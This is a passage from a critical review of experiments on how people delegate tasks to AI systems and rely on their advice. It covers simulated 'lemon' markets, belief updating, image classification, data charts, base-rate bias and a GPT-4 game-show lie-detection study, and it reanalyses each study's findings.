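That conclusion is doubtful because participants' accuracy could only be measured on the reviews they kept. Someone who delegates nine reviews and answers one has an accuracy of either 0% or 100%. In the nine-lemon market, the bar was so low that falling below it usually meant keeping only a few reviews and getting them wrong, so the "less accurate" group would contain many heavy delegators whatever their skill. With full information, the bar was 90%, and the easiest way to beat it was to keep one or two reviews and get them right.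 The relationship was reversed in that group: participants who beat the market delegated far more.

The estimated effects of labels for reviews have the same problem. Among people who were less accurate than the market, labels made no significant difference to delegation with three or six lemons but were associated with less delegation with nine.

### Why people with full information still kept cases

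The fully informed group could always find a system that was right 90% of the time, but they delegated only 57.7% of their cases. This cost them an average of 147 coins, or 49 pence out of a possible £2.70. A small part of the loss came from delegating to lemons by mistake, and the rest came from deciding cases themselves.

The group's earnings imply that people were right on only about 59% of the cases they kept, close to what people usually score on these tasks without help. Keeping cases would have paid off only if they had been right more than 90% of the time, so it made sense only for cases they were very sure about.

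Erlei and colleagues mention risk aversion as a possible reason, but even a cautious person should prefer the higher chance of the same prize, as the theory section explained. The survey answers don't support this explanation either. If risk aversion were the reason, people who said they were more willing to take risks should have delegated more, but if anything they delegated slightly less. This evidence is limited because it comes from a single question about risk in general.

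Overconfidence is more plausible, but the experiment didn't measure how accurate participants expected to be. To justify their choices, they would have had to expect more than 90% accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, despite feedback showing that they were often wrong. It seems unlikely that most people believed this about their average performance. They could more easily have believed it about particular cases, where one detail in a review made the answer seem obvious. People who felt more familiar with a task delegated slightly less but earned no more, so some may have overrated their knowledge.

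A general distrust of technology doesn't explain the reluctance to delegate very well, because people who said they enjoyed engaging with technical systems delegated less than others. A desire to stay in control or to do the task oneself is harder to rule out, since each case kept cost participants only about three pence. Participants may also have felt that researchers who were paying them for 25 minutes of work expected them to do some of it.

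Delegating took some effort too. Only one of the ten systems was good, and its position changed after every case. Participants had to check the systems one by one, so finding the good one would take five or six checks on average, while judging a picture of a mole might take a few seconds. This effort may explain some of the reluctance to delegate, but probably not all of it. In the three-lemon market with accuracy labels, eight of the ten systems had high labels, so the first one a person checked would usually be good enough. Many people in that market still kept cases they should have delegated.

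The 57.7% is also imprecise. If people's individual delegation rates had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, an average over thirty people would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 11 points. Full information was available only in the nine-lemon market, so the experiment can't show how much it would add to accuracy labels where good systems are common.

The systems were simulations, and the lemons were right only 15% of the time. In a task with two categories, that is much worse than a coin flip, and reversing their answers would give 85% accuracy. A real system that fails on new data is more likely to be right about half the time. If the lemons had been right 50% of the time, a system picked at random would have been 78% accurate with three lemons, 66% with six and 54% with nine. Delegating would then have been the better choice in the first two markets, even without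 labels, and only slightly worse in the third. The finding that people delegated too much when lemons were common therefore depends on how bad the lemons were. This matters much less for the finding from the fully informed group, since those participants could avoid lemons.

### Measuring beliefs after every case

Asking people what they expect of the AI and of themselves can reveal more about why they delegate. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, asked 240 American adults both questions at the start of each task and again after every case. The participants judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures, with ten cases of each. They used what appeared to be the same AI assistant throughout. Its answers were scripted to be right on 30% of the grammar cases, 60% of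 the travel cases and 90% of the picture questions. The order of the tasks varied.

In each case, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer for them. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer so, unlike in the market experiment, they learned about the AI whether or not they delegated. Finally, they estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time.

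To judge whether people changed their minds enough, Biswas and colleagues needed to know how firmly they held their first belief. Before each task, they asked participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer turned out to be right, and what they would believe if it turned out to be wrong. Suppose someone starts at 60% and says she would move to 64% after a right answer and to 54% after a wrong one. Her first belief then carries as much weight as nine cases she has already seen. With *n* for this number, Bayes' rule implies that her belief after case *t* should change by

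(outcome − Bayesian belief before the case) / (*n* + *t*),

where the outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. After a right answer in the first case, the change is (1 − 0.6) / (9 + 1), or 4 points. After a wrong answer it is −6 points.

On average, people's beliefs moved in the right direction but only 52% as far as this rule prescribes. If the person in the example saw the AI get nine of ten cases right, she should end up at about 76%, but if she adjusted only as much as people did on average, she would reach 68%. If the AI got three of ten right, she should fall to 44% but would fall only to 52%.

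The exact figure is somewhat uncertain. Many participants gave hypothetical answers that made no sense, such as expecting more of the AI after a mistake, and the strictest analysis used only 3,430 belief changes from 7,200 cases. Looser rules for including data gave similar estimates of 47% to 49%. But all the estimates rely at least partly on the hypothetical answers, and errors in those answers would make people look less responsive than they are. The benchmark also comes from people's predictions about how they would react, so the gap may partly reflect poor predictions.

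Biswas and colleagues also report that beliefs carried over from one task to the next. People whose belief in the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher. Much of this is probably because some people are more optimistic about AI in general. The relationship nearly disappeared when each person was compared only with herself, although that comparison tends to understate carry-over with just two transitions per person. The varied task order provides better evidence that experience with one task affected expectations for another, but only slightly. People who came from the task where the AI was 90% accurate started the next one about 5 points higher than people who came from the 30% task.

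### How belief predicts delegation

People who thought the AI was more accurate were more likely to delegate. A 10-point higher belief in the AI's accuracy was associated with about 21% higher odds of delegating, holding self-confidence constant, while 10 points more self-confidence was associated with about 14% lower odds, holding belief in the AI's accuracy constant.

Biswas and colleagues describe belief in the AI as the main driver of delegation, but its estimated effect is too close to that of self-confidence, given the margins of error, to establish that it matters more. Under the simple rule from the theory section, delegation depends only on the difference between the accuracy people expect from the AI and from themselves, so a one-point increase in belief in the AI and a one-point increase in self-confidence should have equal and opposite effects. The results roughly fit that pattern.

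But people's delegation changed with their beliefs much less sharply than the rule implies. According to the estimates, someone who delegates a third of the time when she rates her own accuracy at 90% and the AI's at 50% would delegate about two thirds of the time if those ratings were reversed. Under the rule, she would go from never delegating to always delegating. This helps explain the behavior of the fully informed group in the market experiment, since even people who believe the AI is much better than they are may keep a substantial share of cases.

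The wording of the questions may explain some of that apparent looseness. Participants rated their confidence in completing "this task" correctly, and they may not have meant those ratings as numerical estimates of their accuracy on the next case. They may also have had good reasons to treat individual cases differently. The beliefs were not randomly assigned, so other differences between people could account for part of the relationship.

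At the same stated belief in the AI, people also delegated more often on travel plans and picture questions than on grammar. One reason may be that planning a trip takes more work than judging a sentence. Because the AI's accuracy was always 30% on grammar and 90% on the picture questions, the experiment can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of the task. Only the grammar task was a two-category classification like spotting fake reviews.

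### What people learn from labels and from feedback

In the market experiment, labels let participants compare two systems before trusting either of them, and they only had to pick the one with the higher number. Feedback couldn't help them choose between the two, because the systems changed after every case. It could only help them judge the market as a whole. Feedback would be more useful to people who use the same AI system every day, since each result would be about the system they will use next.

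The slow updating measured by Biswas and colleagues could explain the mistaken beliefs in the market experiment. If people start out thinking about half the systems are lemons and then update too little, they will overestimate the number of lemons when there are three and underestimate it when there are nine, which is what happened. Nobody tested the connection directly, but slow updating accounts for both errors, while the lack of feedback on kept cases accounts for only one.

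To decide whether to delegate at all, people also need to know their own accuracy, which even an honest label of the AI system's accuracy doesn't provide. Participants in the market experiment had to work it out from feedback on each case they kept. A person who is right on six of her first ten reviews has good evidence that she is less accurate than a 90% system, but only if she keeps count and doesn't blame her four mistakes on bad luck.

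## Experiments on information about the task and one's own ability

People who know exactly how accurate an AI system is can still delegate the wrong cases if they misjudge which ones they will get right themselves. In the theory section's example of easy and hard reviews, choosing well which cases to delegate was worth ten points more than delegating all of them. Several experiments have measured how well people make this choice and whether feedback or information about the task helps them.

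### People delegating to an AI, and the reverse

In *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* (2019), Fügener, Grahl and colleagues had people and Inception v3, an AI image classifier from 2016, classify the same 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, the 2022 journal version, added further experiments. For each photograph, people chose among ten categories, some as similar as two breeds of dog, and each category came with thirteen example pictures.

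The first experiment, in August 2018, compared four arrangements. Its 449 participants, recruited from Mechanical Turk, earned a small fixed payment plus five cents for each correct answer.

| Arrangement | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 149 | 71.7% |
| AI alone | none | 77.0% |
| Person can delegate to the AI | 154 | 74.0% |
| AI can delegate to the person | 146 | 87.0% |

People who could delegate learned the AI's accuracy at the start. For each image, they either picked a category or pressed a button to let the AI answer, and they never saw its answer. In the last arrangement, people classified all 100 images themselves. The researchers then used the AI's answer wherever its confidence score was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, and the person's answer everywhere else.

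The option to delegate raised people's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They would have been more accurate if they had delegated every image. When the AI could delegate images to people instead, the combined accuracy was ten points higher than the AI's alone, and only 3 of the 146 people lowered it below the AI's own accuracy.

Fügener and colleagues calculate that perfect sorting, which counts an image as correct if either the person or the AI gets it right, would have scored 89.9%. Together with the separate accuracies, this implies that the AI alone was right on about 18 images and the person alone on about 13. The AI's simple rule gained ten of the 13 images that a person could add, while people who delegated gained about two of the 18 that the AI could add.

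The comparison is slightly unfair to people, because the AI's rule used a confidence score for each image, while people knew only the AI's average accuracy. But a person who knew exactly which images she would get right wouldn't need to know more about the AI. If she kept those images and delegated the rest, she would also reach 89.9%, since delegating an image she would get wrong can't lower her accuracy.

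### Reluctance, strategy or self-knowledge

Fügener and colleagues considered three explanations for the poor delegation. People may be unwilling to delegate, they may not have worked out a sensible rule for delegating, or they may not know which images they will get wrong. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers ran a second experiment in which 453 people rated their certainty about every image from 1 to 4. One group could delegate as before. The researchers advised another group to delegate every image they rated below 4. In the last group, every image rated below 4 went to the AI automatically.

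| Group | People | Delegation rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 150 | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 157 | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 146 | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Explaining the rule more than doubled the delegation rate, and enforcing it didn't increase the rate any further. So people were willing to delegate once they had a rule to follow. But accuracy rose by only two or three points, and even the group with the enforced rule did no better than the AI alone. The only statistically significant gain was that group's over the first group, and it was barely significant.

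Low effort is also an unlikely explanation. Participants had to pass a quiz and a practice image. They also delegated the images they felt unsure about much more often than the others, a pattern that careless clicking would not produce.

Fügener and colleagues then examined the remaining factor, self-knowledge, by comparing people's average certainty about each image with the share of people who had classified it correctly without help in the first experiment. Certainty rose steeply with accuracy for the 59 images that at least 70% of people got right, but hardly rose for the 41 harder images. Estimated certainty was about the same for an image that one in five people classified correctly (2.8 on the four-point scale) as for one that three in five did (2.9).

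In the first experiment, people delegated about 2% of the time on images that everyone got right and about 18% of the time on images that 70% got right. The rate stayed at about 18% for all harder images. The researchers conclude that people lack "metaknowledge", meaning knowledge of what they do and don't know.

This conclusion understates how much people knew. In the group without advice, people were right on 43% of the images they kept and rated 1, 52% of those rated 2, 68% of those rated 3 and 87% of those rated 4, so the ratings are quite informative. The analysis by image hides this because it averages people who recognized an image with people who didn't. Selecting the images that most people got wrong also tends to pick out those that look easier than they are, so certainty is bound to look misplaced there.

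The enforced rule helped so little partly because people were still wrong on about 13% of the images they felt certain about, and the rule kept all of those from the AI. The AI also seems to have done poorly on many of the images that people found hard. If people in the enforced group were also right on 87% of the images they kept, the AI must have been right on only about 59% of the images it received, well below its usual 77%. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because people in this group seem to have overstated their certainty, perhaps to avoid losing images to the AI. The recommended rule was based on comparing people's accuracy on uncertain images with the AI's accuracy on all images. The relevant comparison is with the AI's accuracy on the uncertain images, where its advantage was much smaller.

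The evidence against reluctance to delegate is also weaker than it appears. No group could delegate to another person, so the experiment can't test for algorithm aversion. Without advice, people delegated only 13% of images to a system they knew to be right 77% of the time.

When the experiment was repeated in 2021, participants' accuracy was only 53%, which Fügener and colleagues attribute to careless work by online participants during the pandemic. Yet half of them delegated at most one image in a hundred, although delegating every image would have raised their accuracy to 77%. Carelessness can explain the wrong answers, but participants who wanted to save effort had good reason to delegate, since it takes less work than comparing a photograph with ten categories. Many people apparently don't consider delegating much of a task unless somebody suggests it.

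### Feedback on one's own answers

Fügener and colleagues tested whether telling people when they are wrong helps them judge their own ability. The experiment had 604 participants and appears only in the 2019 paper. After each of the first 50 images, half of the participants learned whether they had been right and what the correct answer was. During the second 50 images, no one received feedback, and about half of each group could delegate.

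| Group in the second half | Delegation rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, no delegation | none | 71% |
| Feedback, no delegation | none | 71% |
| No feedback, delegation | 19% | 76% |
| Feedback, delegation | 20% | 77% |

Feedback had no detectable effect on either measure. The margin of error for the effect on the delegation rate runs from a drop of about 4 points to a rise of about 7, so the experiment rules out a large effect but not a modest one. The option to delegate raised accuracy by about 5 points, twice as much as in the first experiment, but only to about the AI's level.

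The 2021 experiment gave one group fuller feedback, showing them their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after every image. They delegated 12.4% of images, compared with 12.0% in the group without feedback, and accuracy was again about the same. This is weaker evidence than the earlier experiment because the quality of the work that year was poor.

Feedback could teach people their average accuracy, but it may be much less useful for teaching them to recognize the particular images they will get wrong. Someone who mistakes one breed of dog for another learns something about those two breeds, while the next image may show a bird or a kitchen tool.

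### Charts about the cases and about the AI

Information about the task could also help by showing people what makes a case hard before they decide. In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 240 US participants to judge whether individual Americans earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw each person's age, education, occupation and weekly working hours. In a pilot test, people with this information were right 57% of the time.

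One group could open charts about the data, which showed, for example, what share of people at each level of education earned more than $50,000. Another could open charts about the AI, which showed how often it was right at each level of education. A third group could open both kinds of chart, and a control group could open neither. For each of twelve cases, participants rated how well suited they and the AI each were to it, then decided whether to delegate it. Afterwards they classified all twelve cases themselves, including the ones they had delegated. This gave a measure of each participant's own accuracy on every case, which the market experiment with AI labels lacked.

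The researchers calculated each participant's team accuracy by counting the AI's answers on the cases she delegated and her own answers on the rest. Compared with the control group, team accuracy was 1.7 percentage points higher with charts about the data, 2.5 points higher with charts about the AI and 7.2 points higher with both. Only the last difference, slightly less than one extra correct answer in twelve, was statistically significant.

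The two kinds of chart had opposite effects on delegation. People who saw charts about the AI delegated 1.8 more of their twelve cases than people who saw charts about the data. But people who saw both kinds did not delegate significantly more than the control group, so the amount they delegated probably explains little of their higher accuracy.

Spitzer and colleagues attribute the improvement to better choices about which cases to delegate. That is plausible, because a person who sees both charts can compare how predictable a kind of case is with how well the AI handles it. But charts about the data also help people classify cases themselves. Someone who learns that few people without a high school diploma earn more than $50,000 will classify those cases better, even if she delegates the same cases as before. The reported comparisons don't separate this effect from the effect of better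 delegation.

The participants' ratings may explain why charts about the data did so little on their own. The charts raised people's ratings of their own suitability by about 4 points out of 100. But with ratings of the AI and of a case's difficulty held constant, a 10-point higher self-rating went with about 12% lower odds that the case was classified correctly. The AI was more accurate than the participants, so people who felt more capable tended to keep cases they should have handed over. Spitzer and colleagues describe the added self-confidence as one way the charts improved team accuracy, but in their own estimates higher self-confidence went with lower accuracy.

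These ratings also predicted delegation very strongly. When people rated themselves 10 points higher, their odds of delegating were about 62% lower, and when they rated the AI 10 points higher, the odds were more than twice as high. Both effects are much larger than those Biswas and colleagues found, perhaps because Spitzer and colleagues asked about each case just before the decision rather than about the task in general. As in the image experiments, people acted consistently on their beliefs about each case, and their mistakes came mostly from those beliefs being wrong.

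Even participants who saw both kinds of chart did not choose well which cases to delegate. Spitzer and colleagues report that the human-AI teams did not outperform the AI alone, so participants would have done at least as well by delegating all twelve cases. The researchers don't report how accurate the teams would have been with perfect delegation, but they would have outperformed the AI if participants knew the answer to any case it got wrong.

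People who saw charts about the AI, alone or with the other charts, also reported more mental effort than the control group. With only four facts about each person, they could still use the charts. Reviews and transcripts don't come with a few attributes to chart, so it is less clear what the equivalent information would be for detecting deception.

### When people and AI both have the wrong base rates

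Knowing a task also means knowing how common each category is. People often give this too little weight, a mistake called base-rate neglect. Breast cancer screening is a standard example. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, and that a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women. It will flag 8 of the 10 women with cancer, but also 99 of the 990 healthy ones. Only 8 of the 107 flagged women, or about 7%, have cancer. Someone who ignores how rare the disease is may think the figure is 80%.

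An AI system can make a similar mistake if its training data contain the categories in the wrong proportions, a problem engineers call class imbalance. If a set of symptoms is equally typical of a cold, influenza and dengue fever, the best guess is whichever disease is most common. A system trained on patients of whom 90% had dengue will guess dengue, even in Europe, where it is very rare. Likewise, a classifier trained on equal numbers of genuine and fake reviews would call too many reviews fake on a site where fakes are rare.

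*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to advice from a biased AI. The researchers told 46 participants in Britain that colds are extremely common, influenza is common and dengue is very rare in Europe. Participants then diagnosed 120 invented patients from lists of symptoms. For each patient, they gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis and could then change their own. In half of the cases, the AI was trained on equal numbers of patients with each disease, and in the other half it was trained on data in which about 90% of patients had dengue. The researchers selected the cases so that both systems were right exactly half the time, so a difference in overall accuracy can't explain the results.

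The table shows how often people abandoned their first answer when either they or the AI was right. Each rate is a share of the cases of that kind, averaged over participants.

| Situation | Balanced AI | Unbalanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrong at first, AI right: switched to the right answer | 55% | 12% |
| Person right at first, AI wrong: abandoned the right answer | 42% | 25% |

With the balanced system, people were somewhat more likely to follow good advice than bad. With the unbalanced one, they followed less advice overall and were twice as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the system constantly diagnosing dengue and began to ignore its advice, even when it was right. That would explain the drop in reliance, but not why bad advice changed people's answers more often than good advice did.

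Participants initially took some account of the base rates. Before seeing any advice on a case, they chose dengue less often than a cold, although they chose influenza about as often as a cold. Compared with the balanced system's advice, the unbalanced system's advice doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold. As the trials went on, participants with the unbalanced system also chose dengue more often *before* seeing its verdict, while with the balanced system they chose it less often. Von Felten and colleagues call this a compound bias, in which people gradually adopt the system's distorted base rate.

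However, the experiment can't clearly separate base-rate neglect from sensible learning. The cases chosen for the unbalanced system contained a disproportionate number of patients who really had dengue, and even the balanced set included far more of them than a European doctor would see. Learning to expect more dengue would therefore bring a participant closer to the truth about these patients. A participant who remembered that dengue is very rare would reject many correct dengue verdicts, which the researchers would count as under-reliance.

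The drift would still be harmful outside the laboratory, where there would be no surplus of dengue patients to justify it. The researchers added the analysis of changes over time after registering their plans, and the sample was small, so the drift needs to be confirmed in a larger experiment.

### Noisy images and near-perfect reliance

People sometimes combine their own judgment with an AI's very well. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (2022), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 132 people to sort 256 distorted photographs into sixteen everyday categories, such as bear, bicycle and clock. On 192 of the images, participants saw the AI's advice next to the photograph from the start. The advice was a grid of all sixteen categories, with darker green for those the AI rated more likely. Participants rated their confidence in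 each answer and then saw the correct one.

The researchers trained three versions of the AI, one less accurate than people, one about equal and one better, and assigned 44 participants to each. All three groups were more accurate with the AI than without it. The participants with the weakest AI also outperformed it, so they can't simply have copied its answers. In all three groups, accuracy was close to what participants would have achieved if they had chosen the correct answer every time either their own unaided answer or the AI's was right.

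That benchmark is a little easier to approach than it sounds, because it counts an image as wrong if both the person and the AI would misclassify it alone, and the two together can still get some of those images right. For example, a person who hesitates between a dog and a bear may see that the AI rates a dog and a cat as about equally likely, and choose the dog. Participants also had to classify four of five noisy images correctly before they could start, which kept out careless workers of the kind who probably took part in the 2021 experiments. Even so, the contrast with the poor delegation that Fügener and colleagues found is striking.

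The two sets of experiments differ in several ways.

| | Fügener and colleagues | Tejeda Lemus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people knew about the AI | its average accuracy | its verdict and confidence on each image |
| Categories | ten per image, some very similar | sixteen, all easy to tell apart |
| Main source of difficulty | similar categories, unclear objects | added noise |
| Feedback | only in separate tests | after every image |
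| Confidence ratings | from the second experiment on | on every image |

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues offer three reasons for their participants' success: people know everyday objects well and can tell when they are unsure, rating their confidence makes them think about it, and feedback teaches them when to trust the AI. The other experiments cast doubt on the last two. When Fügener and colleagues asked for a certainty rating on every image, people who could delegate scored 74.8%, almost the same as the 74.0% in the experiment without ratings. Feedback didn't help in either of their tests. It might still be more useful when people can see the AI's confidence, because they can then learn how often the AI is right when it shows a dark or a pale shade of green.

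Familiar categories are a more promising explanation. People know when noise keeps them from making out an object, but someone who confuses two breeds of dog may see the animal clearly and not realize she is wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because visibly poor pictures weren't enough to make people delegate more when Fügener and colleagues tried their photographs at low resolution. People delegated only 7.6% of these images. The AI's accuracy fell to 54%, and people scored 48.1% alone and 51.2% when they could delegate. Accuracy reached about 63% when the researchers instead passed images to people whenever the AI's confidence was below 50%.

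The most important difference may be that Tejeda Lemus and colleagues' participants saw the AI's verdict and confidence level for each image, while people who delegated had to decide without either. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues don't list this among their reasons. A person who can't identify a blurred shape may recognize a bicycle once the AI suggests it, so she doesn't have to predict her own mistakes. To find out how much this matters, researchers would have to give the same people the same images and AI, and vary only whether they see its answer before they decide.

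## Experiments that disclose or hide an AI lie detector's accuracy

People who see an AI system's verdict before deciding must judge how much to rely on it. Bhattacharya and colleagues tested their decision model, described in the theory section, by telling some people how often the system was right and hiding the figure from others.

### Three contestants, one of them truthful

The transcripts come from the television show *To Tell the Truth*. In each round, three contestants claim to be the same person, such as an army captain who has climbed the highest mountains on five continents. The round opens with a sworn statement by that person. A panel then questions the contestants, and only the real one has to answer truthfully. In the captain's round, a panel member asks how high Mount Whitney is, and the contestants answer 20,000, 14,400 and 14,496 feet. A reader who knows that the mountain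 is about 14,500 feet high can probably rule out the man who answered 20,000 but still has to choose between the other two.

Bhattacharya and colleagues transcribed 195 rounds and kept 132 in which the panel had relied mainly on the contestants' words rather than their looks or voices. They gave these transcripts to GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. With suitable instructions, it picked the right contestant in 56% of these rounds, compared with 33% for random guessing.

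The researchers used these guesses to make three advisors, each with its own five transcripts. GPT-4 had guessed correctly on one of the five for the 20% advisor, two for the 40% advisor and three for the 60% advisor. All three advisors were therefore the same AI system, and their accuracy differed because of which transcripts the researchers drew.

The 545 participants, all Americans recruited through Prolific, formed six groups of about 90. Each participant read five transcripts, chose a contestant for each, and rated their own confidence and the text's difficulty. They then saw the AI's guess next to their own and decided which to submit. At the end, the computer picked one transcript at random, and the participant earned three dollars if their final answer for it was right.

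Three of the groups learned nothing about the AI's accuracy. The others read, for instance, that it had found the right person in one of the five transcripts, "which is equal to a 20% accuracy rate". Nobody learned during the task whether the AI was right about any particular transcript, so people without an accuracy figure had no feedback to correct their expectations.

### What disclosure changed

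The switch rates in the table are shares of all transcripts, not just of disagreements. The changes in accuracy come from unrounded figures.

| Advisor | Accuracy disclosed? | Own accuracy | Switch rate | Final accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | no | 30.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% | −4.6 |
| 20% | yes | 25.5% | 13.6% | 25.1% | −0.4 |
| 40% | no | 39.8% | 24.3% | 37.5% | −2.2 |
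| 40% | yes | 41.8% | 17.1% | 44.0% | +2.2 |
| 60% | no | 37.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% | +10.4 |
| 60% | yes | 36.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% | +10.0 |

Without the accuracy figure, people relied on all three advisors about equally, switching on 22% to 25% of transcripts. Disclosing it reduced switching to 14% for the 20% advisor and 17% for the 40% advisor, but made no clear difference for the 60% advisor. The drop for the 20% advisor amounts to about two fewer switches for every five people. These results held when the researchers accounted for people's confidence and how difficult they found each transcript.

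The 20% advisor lowered participants' accuracy when its own accuracy was hidden. The 91 people in that group went from 137 correct answers out of 455 to 116. The group that saw the figure went from 116 to 114. (The paper's text gives this as a gain of 0.4 percentage points, but its accuracy rates show a loss.) The 40% advisor was about as accurate as the participants, so following it could hardly help or hurt them on average, and neither group's accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount. Both groups with the 60% advisor gained about ten percentage points.

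Bhattacharya and colleagues don't report how often people disagreed with the AI, so it's hard to say how persuasive it was. If people's guesses and the 60% advisor's had been unrelated, they would have differed on about 65% of transcripts. A switch rate of 25% would then mean that people switched in nearly four out of ten disagreements. The true share is probably higher, because people and the AI seem to have made some of the same mistakes. On the 20% advisor's transcripts, participants scored only 28% by themselves, which is worse than guessing, so the impostors who misled GPT-4 apparently misled people too.

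This overlap also complicates comparisons between advisors, since a worse advisor came with different texts. The comparison between hidden and disclosed accuracy avoids this problem because both groups read the same five transcripts. But five is a small number, and another five might give different results.

### What people expected of the AI

At the end of the experiment, participants estimated how many of the AI's five guesses were right. In all three groups not told the AI's accuracy, the median answer was three, or 60%, and the averages were between 54% and 58%. These participants expected roughly the same accuracy from every advisor, which fits their nearly equal switch rates. The disclosed accuracy of the 20% and 40% advisors was lower than this estimate, and people who saw it relied on those advisors less. The 60% advisor's disclosed accuracy was about what people already expected.

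For each additional guess people expected the AI to get right, they were about 4 percentage points more likely to switch to its answer on a given transcript, holding their confidence and the perceived difficulty constant. This evidence is weaker than it seems because people gave their estimates after choosing, when those who had submitted several of the AI's guesses had a reason to say the guesses were good.

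Participants' average estimate of the AI's accuracy, 56%, equals GPT-4's accuracy on all 132 transcripts. They misjudged the 20% advisor because the researchers had picked texts on which the AI did unusually badly. The same thing could happen to someone who uses a generally decent lie detector on a kind of text it handles poorly.

An ordinary accuracy label wouldn't protect that person. The figure in the experiment described the AI's accuracy on the five transcripts each participant saw, which nobody can know in advance outside a laboratory. An honest label for GPT-4 would have given its general accuracy of 56%, which is what people already expected, so they would probably have relied on its guesses as much as before. The experiment therefore supports disclosing a system's accuracy on the kind of case at hand more strongly than it supports disclosing a single overall figure.

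Later tests suggest that 60% accuracy can be too much to expect. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) tested how well Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, could judge whether people were lying. Its best result over 12 studies was 57.7%, on statements about feelings toward friends. That is less impressive than GPT-4's 56% on the game show, because guessing between two possible answers scores about 50%. In an article from Michigan State University (2025), Markowitz describes the work as partly a caution to professionals who use language models to detect lies. The results don't show how well the much stronger models released since would do.

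### How much disclosure protects people from a bad advisor

The main evidence that disclosure protects people is that their accuracy fell by almost five points with the 20% advisor when they weren't told how accurate it was, but barely fell when they were told. But the two groups ended at almost the same accuracy. They differed mainly in their starting accuracy, which was 30.1% in the group without disclosure and 25.5% in the group with it. That gap must be due to chance, because neither group knew anything about the AI yet.

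A group that starts with more correct answers can lose more by following a poor advisor. If everyone had always followed the AI that was right 20% of the time, both groups would have ended at exactly 20% accuracy. The group that wasn't told the AI's accuracy would have lost 10.1 percentage points, and the group that was told would have lost 5.5. The group that wasn't told actually lost 4.6 points, or 46% of its possible loss. At the same rate, the other group would have lost about 2.5 points, but it lost only 0.4. Disclosure therefore probably prevented a loss of about two points, rather than the four suggested by comparing the groups' losses directly.

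A further test by Bhattacharya and colleagues raises more doubt. They recruited about 180 more people, roughly 30 for each combination of advisor and disclosure, and asked them to estimate the AI's accuracy before they saw its guesses or any accuracy figure. A correct estimate earned $1.50. The estimates averaged about 63%, slightly higher than in the main experiment, and people with the 20% advisor followed it much more often than those in the main experiment did.

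| 20% advisor | Switch rate, main experiment | Switch rate, estimate first | Change in accuracy, main experiment | Change in accuracy, estimate first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy hidden | 22% | 31% | −4.6 points | −4.7 points |
| Accuracy disclosed | 14% | 23% | −0.4 points | −6.7 points |

Disclosure still seemed to reduce switching, but it no longer prevented the loss of correct answers. People who had seen the accuracy figure lost ten correct answers out of 150, compared with seven for people who hadn't. With so few people, that difference means little. But the loss after disclosure was significantly larger when people had stated their expectations first than it was in the main experiment.

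The researchers had suspected that people adjust their choices to fit beliefs they have just stated, so the main experiment asked about beliefs last. Someone who has bet that three of five guesses were correct may find it hard to act on learning that only one was. If so, a warning about a poor system may work less well on people who have already told others that they trust it. This is speculative but would be easy to test.

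The design also limited how people could respond to learning that the AI was inaccurate. Someone who had agreed with the 20% advisor on three transcripts could work out that at least two of those answers were wrong. But they could not change the answers, because they had to submit either their own guess or the AI's, and the two were the same.

### Why disclosing the best advisor's accuracy made no difference

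Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that transparency is less critical when the AI is highly capable, since people with the 60% accurate advisor did equally well whether or not they were told its accuracy. But both groups would have done better by always submitting the advisor's guess, which would have made them right 60% of the time instead of 46% to 48%. They gained about ten of the 23 percentage points they could have gained this way. At three dollars for a correct answer, the points they missed were worth about 40 cents a person.

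The main obstacle was probably overconfidence. People with an advisor that was 60% accurate rated their own chance of being right at 60% on average, but they were right only 37% of the time. People who believe they are as accurate as the AI have no reason to prefer its guesses. The disclosed figure matched what they expected of the AI and contained no information about their own accuracy.

These confidence ratings deserve some trust because the researchers paid for honest ones. A person who reported a probability *p* of being right earned approximately

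1 − (1 − *p*)² dollars if she was right, and 1 − *p*² dollars if she was wrong.

Participants who reported a 60% chance of being right earned 84 cents if they were right and 64 cents if they were wrong. Under this rule, people earn the most on average by reporting their true belief. The slider started at 50%, which paid 75 cents either way. Someone who thought her chance was 35% would gain only about two cents on average by moving the slider to 35%. This may explain why some unsure people left it at 50%, but not why the average report was above 60%.

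People were also no less confident on the transcripts where they did worst. They scored 28% on those that came with the 20% advisor, but rated their confidence at 62% to 65% and found the texts about as difficult as the others. As with the hard photographs that Fügener and colleagues used, people seemed not to notice which cases were misleading them.

Overconfidence doesn't explain all of the under-reliance. In the group that knew their advisor was 60% accurate, at least half of the confidence ratings were 56.5% or lower. If the AI disagreed with two thirds of the judgments that people rated below 60%, switching in all of those cases would have meant switching on about a third of all transcripts. They switched on 23%. People who knew their advisor was 20% accurate relied on it too much, switching on 14% of transcripts when hardly any switch made sense. Biswas and colleagues found a similarly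 weak link between beliefs and delegation.

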